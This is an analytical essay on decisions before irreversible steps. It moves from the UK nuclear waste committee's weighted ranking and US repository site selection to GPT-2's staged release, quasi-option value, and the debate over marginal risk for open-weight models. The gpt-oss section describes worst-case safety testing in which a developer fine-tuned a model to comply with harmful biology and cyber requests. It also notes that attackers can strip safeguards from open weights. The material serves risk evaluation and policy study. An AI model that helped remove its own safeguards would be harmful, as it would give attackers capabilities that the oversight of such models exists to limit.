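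The committee assigned weights to both the sub-criteria and the headings above them, and checked repeatedly that the results made sense. Amenity, with four sub-criteria, received 1.7% of the weight, while flexibility, with only one, received 16%. Dividing a heading into more sub-criteria evidently did not determine its weight, although a different criteria tree might have produced somewhat different weights.

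The first column of figures gives the committee's weights. The second gives a set it built later to represent the views of environmental groups.

| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Environmental groups' case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
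| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Implementability | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The committee left two headline criteria out of the model: cost and public safety after 300 years. Cost estimates were very uncertain and differed less between options than the committee had expected. It stopped at 300 years for safety because it did not think anyone could rely on a store for longer than that, so there was no common period for comparison. Specialists judged the long-term safety of disposal separately and had high or very high confidence in it. Sceptics replied that nobody could verify such a claim over a million years, and that a 300-year comparison was irrelevant. They have a case, since the harm people fear most from a repository would come long after those 300 years.

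### The ranking and the tests

For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, phased disposal ranked first, with ordinary geological disposal close behind. Both ranked above all the storage options, which did worse mainly on the burden on future generations and on safety in the first 300 years, because a store becomes dangerous if people stop looking after it.

So an option that is hard to reverse beat one that later generations can undo, even though flexibility was among the four most heavily weighted criteria. Storage keeps the choice open only while institutions exist that can act on it, and the committee found it difficult to argue that institutional control would definitely last even for decades. The power to correct a hosted AI model likewise depends on its provider staying in business and attentive.

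A weight of 23.3% looks more exact than anyone's opinion can be, and this is a common complaint about the whole method. The usual answer is sensitivity testing, in which analysts change the weights and scores to see whether the ranking changes too. CoRWM reports several such tests:

- When the committee halved the weight on burden, disposal still came ahead of storage. This also answers much of the worry about double counting.
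- Disposal stayed ahead when the committee used the highest cost estimates for disposal and the lowest for storage.
- Flexibility would need about 35% of the total weight, more than twice what it had, before storage overtook geological disposal. In the invented example above, the two options also draw level at 35%, with 59.0 each.
- In the environmental groups' case, the committee changed the scores as well as the weights. It assumed that disposal would leave as much of a burden as storage, and that a phased repository would be no more flexible than a sealed one. Geological disposal still came first, but underground local stores were extremely close behind, and phased disposal fell below some of the stores.

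Disposal therefore kept its advantage over storage under unfavourable assumptions, but phased disposal lost its advantage over ordinary disposal, which depended on a single disputed judgement about flexibility. Some specialists had thought an open repository even more flexible than a store, since people could close it fairly easily, whereas a store would need much further work before it became a permanent solution. Most committee members doubted that anyone would ever take waste out of a repository, and phased disposal loses its lead if it is given a low score for flexibility.

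The result was also less robust for some materials. Disposal led only narrowly for uranium, which is less hazardous and could become fuel. Small changes in the weights on burden and flexibility would have put a central underground store first.

Tests like these show which changes would alter the answer, but not how likely those changes are. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, compared the committee's work with the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change that used simulations to put probabilities on outcomes. They concluded that the committee would have handled uncertainty better with explicit probabilities. Morton had helped to run the committee's analysis, which makes the criticism more persuasive.

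### A compromise that no weights will choose

Even if every score is correct, adding up weighted scores can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose three options score (100, 0), (45, 45) and (0, 100) on two criteria. If the criteria have weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the totals are 100*w*, 45 and 100(1 − *w*). Either *w* or 1 − *w* must be at least one half, so one of the extreme options always gets 50 or more. The middle option therefore never wins, whatever the weights, though many sensible people would prefer it to an option that fails completely on something they care about.

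The scores may be wrong because they were calculated on a straight-line scale. If the first improvements on each criterion matter most, the analyst should use a curve. For example, taking the square root of each score and multiplying by 10 leaves 0 and 100 unchanged but raises 45 to 67.1. The middle option then wins whenever *w* is between about 33% and 67%.

This is a good reply if the original 45 was a measurement, such as 45% of the possible reduction in dose. It is weaker if the 45 already expressed how much the person valued that level, because the analyst would then be changing the scale to get the desired answer. Someone who still prefers the compromise cares about balance itself, and such preferences are not additive. Multiplying the scores would describe them better, because an option that scores 0 on any criterion would then score 0 overall. Other methods compare options in pairs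 (outranking) or apply vetoes.

Phased disposal was also a compromise, but it ranked first without the use of a curve. The specialists scored it nearly as high as ordinary disposal for sparing future generations, and higher than either alternative for flexibility. Its critics disputed that it did so well on both criteria.

### From the ranking to a recommendation

After the model had ranked the options, the committee met in Edinburgh in April 2006 for a "holistic assessment", where members said which option they would choose for each kind of waste and why. Like the model, most favoured some form of geological disposal for most wastes. But some members wanted boreholes for plutonium because it would be hard to steal back from one, even though boreholes had scored badly in the model because the technology was still immature. Members also sometimes gave flexibility more importance in the discussion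 than its 16% weight in the model would suggest.

Committee members drew different conclusions from the same public responses. In the citizens' panels, the schools project and the discussion groups, between 58% and 61% chose storage or phased disposal, so one member concluded that the public wanted to be able to retrieve the waste. In the same exercises, between 60% and 97% chose some form of disposal, so other members concluded that the public wanted burial. Both counts include the people who chose phased disposal. When the committee raised the question again in a later round, citizens appeared to confirm that they wanted some form of disposal.

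The members unanimously preferred to close a repository early, although phased disposal had scored highest. They could not agree whether to recommend early closure, so they left the question open for further debate. The whole committee endorsed the draft recommendations, though one member recorded a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal.

The committee proposed combining geological disposal with secure storage in the meantime, in case the repository was late or never opened. This combination was not one of the 14 options. The plan included a review before each stage, and communities would volunteer to host the site and could withdraw up to a defined point. The irreversible step would therefore come at the end of a long series of reversible ones. Analysing the separate options helped the members design a better one, which is arguably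 more useful than ranking them.

The government accepted the staged approach in October 2006 (IEMA, *Radioactive waste disposal plan*, 2006). The Royal Society had welcomed the draft recommendations in July but hoped for a more detailed scientific rationale (*CoRWM*, 2006). Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, call the recommendations "remarkably well-received", but they had worked on the analysis and so are not neutral. Most environmental groups still opposed disposal as the final destination, though even partial agreement was an achievement after three decades of failure.

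### Five American sites

The United States had used similar methods 20 years earlier to compare actual places. Its Nuclear Waste Policy Act required the energy secretary to nominate at least five possible repository sites and recommend three of them to the president for detailed study. The study involved digging exploratory shafts and might cost as much as $1 billion per site, according to *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987).

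The department first combined its rankings of the sites using three simple methods. Reviewers, including a board of the National Research Council, objected that two of the methods had no firm basis in theory and that the department had not applied the third properly. The department therefore turned to multiattribute utility analysis, a version of multi-criteria analysis in which the scores also reflect a person's attitude to risk. The results are in the Department of Energy's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization*, and Merkhofer and Keeney described the evaluation in a journal article.

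As in Britain, the department separated technical judgements from values, but it planned to take the value judgements from its own management and staff. Official guidelines had also ranked safety after the repository closed as most important. For the period before closure, they ranked radiation safety first, then the environment and local communities, and ease and cost last.

Even so, *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later paper that examined the scores for the period before closure, found that construction cost largely determined the results. This can easily happen when sites differ greatly in cost but only slightly in expected harm. An official ranking of the criteria by importance does little to prevent it, because the ranking doesn't include how much the sites differ on each criterion.

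On 28 May 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State over Richton Dome in Mississippi and Davis Canyon in Utah (Department of Energy, 1986). He chose Hanford even though the department's own scientists and consultants had ranked it last of the five for the periods both before and after closure.

A respectable argument for departing from the ranking is that the three best sites may not be the best set of three, because they may share a weakness. Three of the five sites were in salt, so studying only those would have left the country with no studied alternative if salt proved unsuitable. Hanford was in basalt and Yucca Mountain in volcanic tuff, so any set with three kinds of rock had to include both. The Department of Energy had also written in 1985, before the results, that the analysis alone would not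 decide the choice and that diversity of rock types would count.

The model scored each site by itself, but diversity of rock types is a property of a set of sites. The weights therefore could not show how much worse a site the secretary would accept to get a different type of rock. Opponents in Washington State could see that the department had chosen the lowest-ranked site, but they had no figure for what it had gained in return. In 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

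## GPT-2 in 2019: the value of waiting before an irreversible step

Britain's nuclear waste committee put the irreversible step at the end of a series of reversible ones. In 2019 OpenAI tried something similar by publishing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

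### Four sizes in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code.

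OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It had not yet set a release schedule, but it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

OpenAI adopted a staged release in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and let selected partners study the larger ones. Between stages, people would have time to assess the models, and OpenAI could study the effects of each release before the next. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that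 OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

### What OpenAI learned

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI found during the delay. Its staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some users discussed abusing GPT-2 after the announcement, probably because of the press coverage, but there was less of this by mid-May. These users seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing code. The findings were reassuring about amateurs and spammers, but they were much weaker evidence about governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2 and were unlikely to discuss their plans on a forum.

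Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. On a 10-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. This is the clearest example of evidence from one stage helping OpenAI decide on the next, because it could compare an unreleased model with one that was already public.

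OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights despite evidence that the model could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned it on extremist writing from four ideologies and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

OpenAI's best detector distinguished the full model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. The difference mattered because people wrote most of the text online. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them from a model, and its detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

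The detection results also showed a weakness in releasing a model's smaller versions first. A simple detector was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74% of the time about text from the largest. Guessing would be right half the time. Detectors trained on a small version's text also did worse on a larger version's. A developer that studied only the smallest version would therefore have been too optimistic about detecting text from the larger ones. OpenAI avoided this mistake by testing the unreleased versions too, but it could not observe how the public would use them.

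Information is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. By November other developers had released larger language models, so holding back GPT-2 can't have protected much. OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give other developers an example of the full process.

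Partners who study a model before its full release may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they depend on the developer for early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets a model early.

### Copies

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One of these was a single student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on computers that Google let him use for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

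Leahy changed his mind about publishing his copy of GPT-2 after talking to OpenAI and to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. He still stood by most of his original arguments for publishing. His copy also turned out to be poor. *Addendum* compares the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, his scored 43.8 and OpenAI's scored 18.7, and he doubted that his was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

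Two master's students at Brown University published their copy of GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that two students with no language modeling experience had shown it was not.

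The February announcement was itself an irreversible step. OpenAI had told everyone that the method worked, described it in a paper and published a small example. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy after that, because motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI released nothing more.

### Critics

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, found that the reaction among academic language researchers was largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention.

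OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, where researchers keep a software flaw secret until the supplier fixes it. The digital rights group EFF objected that no supplier could fix people's readiness to believe fake news, so no finite delay would reduce the risk. This goes a little too far, since a delay gives people time to build detectors. But EFF was right that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment of them, and had named no date or condition for ending the delay.

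In The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), the editor Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. He thought the public would learn to distrust generated text as it had learned to distrust edited photographs. He asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended OpenAI by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

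A fixed release date would have addressed EFF's complaint, but a developer that commits to one gives others time to prepare at the expense of its own ability to act on what it learns before then.

OpenAI had no formal way to weigh these arguments. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to compare harms and benefits before publication and saw an urgent need for principled frameworks. Economists had been studying one part of the problem, the value of waiting before an irreversible step, since the 1970s.

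### Quasi-option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible decisions, such as whether to dam a wild valley. A government that leaves the valley alone this year can still dam it next year, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. An analyst will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and assume that nobody will learn anything more.

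Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, and Michael Hanemann (1989) helped make the definition precise. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting to a decision-maker who will learn and act on the information, minus its value to one who will not.

An invented example shows how to calculate the value of waiting. There are two periods, and published weights bring a benefit of 10 in each. With probability 0.3 the model is harmful, and if its weights have been published by the second period, they cause harm of 50 in that period. Suppose for now that the developer learns at the start of the second period whether the model is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

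Publishing at once is worth

10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

Waiting, and then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

An analyst who ignores learning assumes that a developer who waits will face the same uncertainty later. Publishing in the second period would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would never publish, and the analyst values waiting at 0. Waiting is worth 7 when learning is counted, so the quasi-option value is 7 − 0 = 7. Including it changes the decision from publishing at once, which is worth 5, to waiting.

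The developer gains 7 − 5 = 2 by waiting instead of publishing now, not 7. The quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If the probability of harm is only 0.1, publishing now is worth 20 − 5 = 15 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the developer waited but learned nothing, it would publish in the second period for 10 − 5 = 5, so the quasi-option value is 9 − 5 = 4. But waiting is still worth 6 less than publishing now. In this example, waiting is better only if the probability of harm is above 25%.

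Hosted access changes the comparison because the developer can withdraw it. Suppose hosting brings the full benefit, and the developer withdraws access if the model proves harmful.

| Option | Model safe (70%) | Model harmful (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Host now, then decide | 20 | 10 | 17 |

Hosting yields 10 in the first period and preserves the 7 gained by being able to decide later. It will bring less than the full benefit because some users need their own copy. If the developer keeps the model hosted throughout, hosting is better than waiting as long as it delivers more than 7/17, or about 41%, of the benefit. If the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights once they prove safe, even a small benefit in the first period makes hosting better than waiting. Both comparisons assume that hosting is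 safe until the developer withdraws the model and that nobody steals the weights.

The table also shows why OpenAI's delay is hard to judge in hindsight. In 70% of cases the model is safe, and a developer that waited gets 10 when it could have had 20. Waiting therefore usually looks like a mistake afterwards, even though it was the better choice before anyone knew whether the model was safe. So the lack of misuse of GPT-2 doesn't prove that OpenAI should have released the full model in February.

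### When waiting is worth less

The value of 7 assumes that the developer learns whether the model is harmful before publishing it. Suppose the developer's tests always pass safe models but miss some harmful ones. Each missed model brings a benefit of 10 and harm of 50, a net loss of 40. If the tests catch 80% of harmful models, waiting is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 4.6, slightly less than publishing now. Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 83%. OpenAI's monitoring of forums probably would not have met that standard for misuse by governments.

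In some cases, the harm can be discovered only through public use. Waiting then provides no new information, so its value falls to 0, and publishing now, which has a value of 5, is better. Staged release partly solves this problem by letting the public use a small version whose harm is limited. But the results carry over only if the small version is similar enough to the large one, and GPT-2's detection tests gave reason to doubt that it was.

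A rival may also make waiting pointless. Suppose another company will publish an equally capable model, so the same harm occurs in the second period whatever the developer does. Publishing now is still worth 20 − 15 = 5. If the developer waits, it may as well publish in the second period, since withholding the model would prevent no harm. Waiting then brings a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15, for a total of −5.

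If the rival only might publish, with probability *r*, waiting is worth

7 × (1 − *r*) − 5 × *r* = 7 − 12*r*

Publishing now is better once *r* is above one in six. This threshold is low because waiting had an advantage of only 2 to begin with.

The replications of GPT-2 suggest that *r* was high by August 2019, although Leahy's copy shows that a substitute may not be as good as the original. How soon substitutes arrive also matters, and the Kimi K3 case includes measurements of that lag.

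### Delay is irreversible too

A developer that waits permanently loses the first period's benefit of 10. The example includes this loss but not lasting damage from the delay, such as an attack that defenders could have stopped with the model. In the original example, where waiting is better by 2, lasting damage of more than 2 makes publishing now the better choice. A developer can try to reduce this damage by giving defenders the model during the wait, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

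GPT-2 posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers who built GROVER, a similar model that wrote fake news, found that its largest version recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. They saw this as a reason to release such models for defence. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also made misuse possible and that defences were imperfect. It then found in its own tests that detectors improved when trained on a larger model's writing, so keeping the largest GPT-2 private could have held back work on detecting it.

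In May, as a compromise, OpenAI published text generated by all four versions, including the two whose weights it had not released, with about 250,000 samples for each version and setting. The samples let researchers train detectors without giving spammers a way to generate new text on demand.

A delay may also change what other developers do. EFF feared that OpenAI's decision would weaken the custom of publishing AI research, and Zhang feared that others would follow OpenAI and end the culture of openness that had helped the field. If they were right, the loss could continue long after OpenAI had published the model. Leahy, however, came to value a precedent that would let researchers delay a release without ridicule. A decision analysis could count either effect, but only by guessing how far other developers would follow one company's example.

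It is also not obvious when to stop waiting. In 2023, Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release and thought that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite conclusions about delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may be open to dangerous misuse, a risk society learns about over time. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated firms do not adopt it at the best pace if they do not bear all the damage they cause. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this.

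They also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress should lead to slower adoption. The two-period example can produce a similar result. If the benefit and the harm in the second period are both *g* times as large as before, publishing now is worth 10 + 10*g* − 15*g*, or 10 − 5*g*, and waiting is worth 7*g*. When *g* is 0.5, publishing now is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 3.5. When *g* is 2, publishing now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 14. The faster the stakes grow, the less the first period's benefit matters compared with making the right choice in the second period.

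In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes that regulators learn about harm from real-world use. Under that assumption, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner and lets people respond. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans also worries about the downsides of caution. In a 2024 draft, he cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

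The disagreement is mostly about where information about harms comes from. If it arrives with time, as Acemoglu and Lensman suppose, a delay can be worthwhile. If it comes only from use, a delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harm. Each assumption may hold for different harms from the same model. Laboratory tests can show whether a model writes convincing propaganda, but probably not whether students who use it learn less.

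Both models concern how fast an economy adopts AI, not the publication of weights. Learning from use helps only if someone can act on what they learn, which is much easier with a hosted model. Gans's argument therefore supports hosting a model early more strongly than it supports publishing its weights early.

However, hosting may fail to reveal some harms. Some misuse may occur only when people can run a model without the provider watching, or after they fine-tune away its safeguards. The developer can imitate some of these conditions by letting testers modify the model in private, but it would have to publish the weights to learn what happens under the rest.

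## gpt-oss in 2025: judging open weights by the risk they add

In 2025, before publishing the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI privately trained copies of the larger one for harmful tasks. It estimated the worst others could do with the weights, and asked how much of that they could already do with other models. The company had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. It published the weights on 5 August.

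### A worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually tested the version they planned to publish and reported how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this missed the main danger, because an attacker can retrain open weights before using them. The OpenAI team further trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

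The team compared the retrained copies with three of the strongest open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of the "High" danger level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they would otherwise have.

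The biology copy answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on every OpenAI test except one, where it scored a point higher. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found the copy about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. The copy was generally the most capable of the open models, so Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

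In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The copy scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early. A lack of hacking knowledge would be more reassuring, because developers are trying to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers. A year later Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

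OpenAI's comparison of open models was uneven because it did not retrain its rivals' models as it had retrained gpt-oss. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That is the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to publish. But OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since the team used fairly little training data and simple tools.

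OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the outside review of the study's method, which left the decision to publish with OpenAI. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang read an early draft of the study, received unpublished details and questioned its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. As a result, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures unavailable online.

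OpenAI based that decision largely on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to High in biology or cybersecurity. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI put no figure on "significantly", but it thought the release would not, because existing open models came close on most of the tests.

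### What marginal risk measures

By comparing gpt-oss with other open models, OpenAI was estimating its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. For each kind of misuse, they propose six steps:

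1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies against its framework for assessing misuse risk and found six incomplete. It also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and found that the marginal risk of open weights differed between them. It judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models too. It judged the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models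 had made it much easier for people without special skills to produce such images of particular victims, and there was no good defence.

OpenAI's study thoroughly examined the attacker and what the model could do, which are steps 1 and 4. It treated test scores as all that mattered, though Wallace and colleagues note that models also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain. This gap matters because a model that scores no higher than its rivals can still add risk if it runs on a cheaper computer. The smaller gpt-oss model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, but OpenAI did its adversarial training on the larger one.

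Kapoor and colleagues warn that their steps are not a complete method for deciding on a release, because the steps provide no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits and leave out what is lost by withholding the weights. An estimate of marginal risk helps set the probabilities in the formula for V(a), but somebody still has to supply the values.

### From a comparison to a policy

The concept of marginal risk had entered US policy a year before gpt-oss. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open weights, and NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, published it on 30 July 2024 (NTIA, 2024). NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies or less powerful models, and additional to what previously published weights had already produced.

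Such effects are hard to demonstrate because researchers mostly study models that have already been released. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect and evaluate evidence, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

That resembles a decision to wait, but it keeps fewer options open than the developer's wait did in the two-period example. A government that waits can still restrict the next model, but it can't recall one that a developer has published in the meantime. NTIA conceded that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after the models were published. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish an unsafe open model. That warning fits poorly with its own definition, which excludes any risk that published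 weights already pose.

President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. The order had also set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers, which could have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted. By July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models and saw growing support for American leadership in them. NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights was still being followed in practice, but the monitoring it had also advised had lost some of its legal support. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, members of Congress from both parties have still repeatedly proposed allowing open release of frontier models only if their risk is low.

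### The moving baseline

Marginal risk is useful because it measures the harm that withholding a model would prevent. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and would carry out 103 if a new model's weights became public. Withholding the weights would prevent 3 attacks a year, and the developer should weigh those 3 against the benefits of release. An analyst who attributes all 103 to the model will reject models even when withholding them would protect hardly anyone.

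This calculation causes problems when developers repeat it. Suppose every developer may publish a model that adds no more than 5% to the current number of attacks, and each new model adds exactly 5%.

| Release | Attacks a year before it | Attacks it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0 | 5.0 | 105.0 |
| 4th | 115.8 | 5.8 | 121.6 |
| 10th | 155.1 | 7.8 | 162.9 |
| 15th | 198.0 | 9.9 | 207.9 |
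| 20th | 252.7 | 12.6 | 265.3 |

Each release meets the rule by adding only 5% to the existing number of attacks, but after 20 releases there are more than two and a half times as many attacks as at the start. If each release came from a different company, every company could truthfully say that it had added only 5%.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. In the example above, a limit of 5 additional attacks per release would slow the growth but not stop it, since 20 releases could still raise the total from 100 to 200.

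The baseline changed while OpenAI was evaluating gpt-oss. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained copy had beaten in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model any safer. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba then published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without comparable evaluations. Those companies could have counted gpt-oss in their own baseline.

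Wallace and colleagues saw this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold was an absolute limit, which makes its decision easier to defend than one based on comparison alone. But Özcan and colleagues object that the whole approach relies on a changing standard and on the company's internal rules, without outside oversight. They have a point even about the High threshold, because in biology it depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what they would otherwise have. If that includes the open models already available, the threshold rises as those models improve.

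A baseline that includes hosted models can also understate the risk that open weights add over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that providers can withdraw hosted models quickly, while published weights stay available. An open model that only matches a hosted one adds little risk on the day of release, but it adds a good deal if the provider later withdraws the hosted model because people are misusing it.

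This dispute involves two different decisions. The developer of the 20th model in the table can prevent 12.6 attacks a year by withholding it, while all 20 developers together would have prevented 165.3 if they had withheld theirs. A company deciding alone is right to use the smaller number, but a government writing a rule for all of them should use the larger one. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on these lines that the comparison is anti-cooperative, because developers ought to be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. It adds that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering lives.

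Companies may also be wrong to assume that following a competitor adds no risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. A second careless company can therefore add harm even if its model has no new capabilities.

### The defenders' reply and some remedies

A fixed baseline can disadvantage careful developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", but fears that static ones will hold back a developer while its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. The public would then bear much the same risk, possibly from a less careful supplier.

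The table also assumes that defences do not improve. If improved defences prevented 5% of attacks after each release, the total after 20 releases would be about 95, slightly below where it started. If they prevented only 2%, it would be about 177. AI Frontiers favours defences further downstream, where security companies fix flaws and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons, and argues that precautions aimed at models fall disproportionately on open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and stay about six months ahead of open ones, there will be time to warn people and prepare for AI systems that might try to seize power. Its author finds human misuse more troubling.

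These replies show that more open models need not mean more harm, but they don't show that defences are keeping up. A developer that relies on defences should say which ones and who will pay for them.

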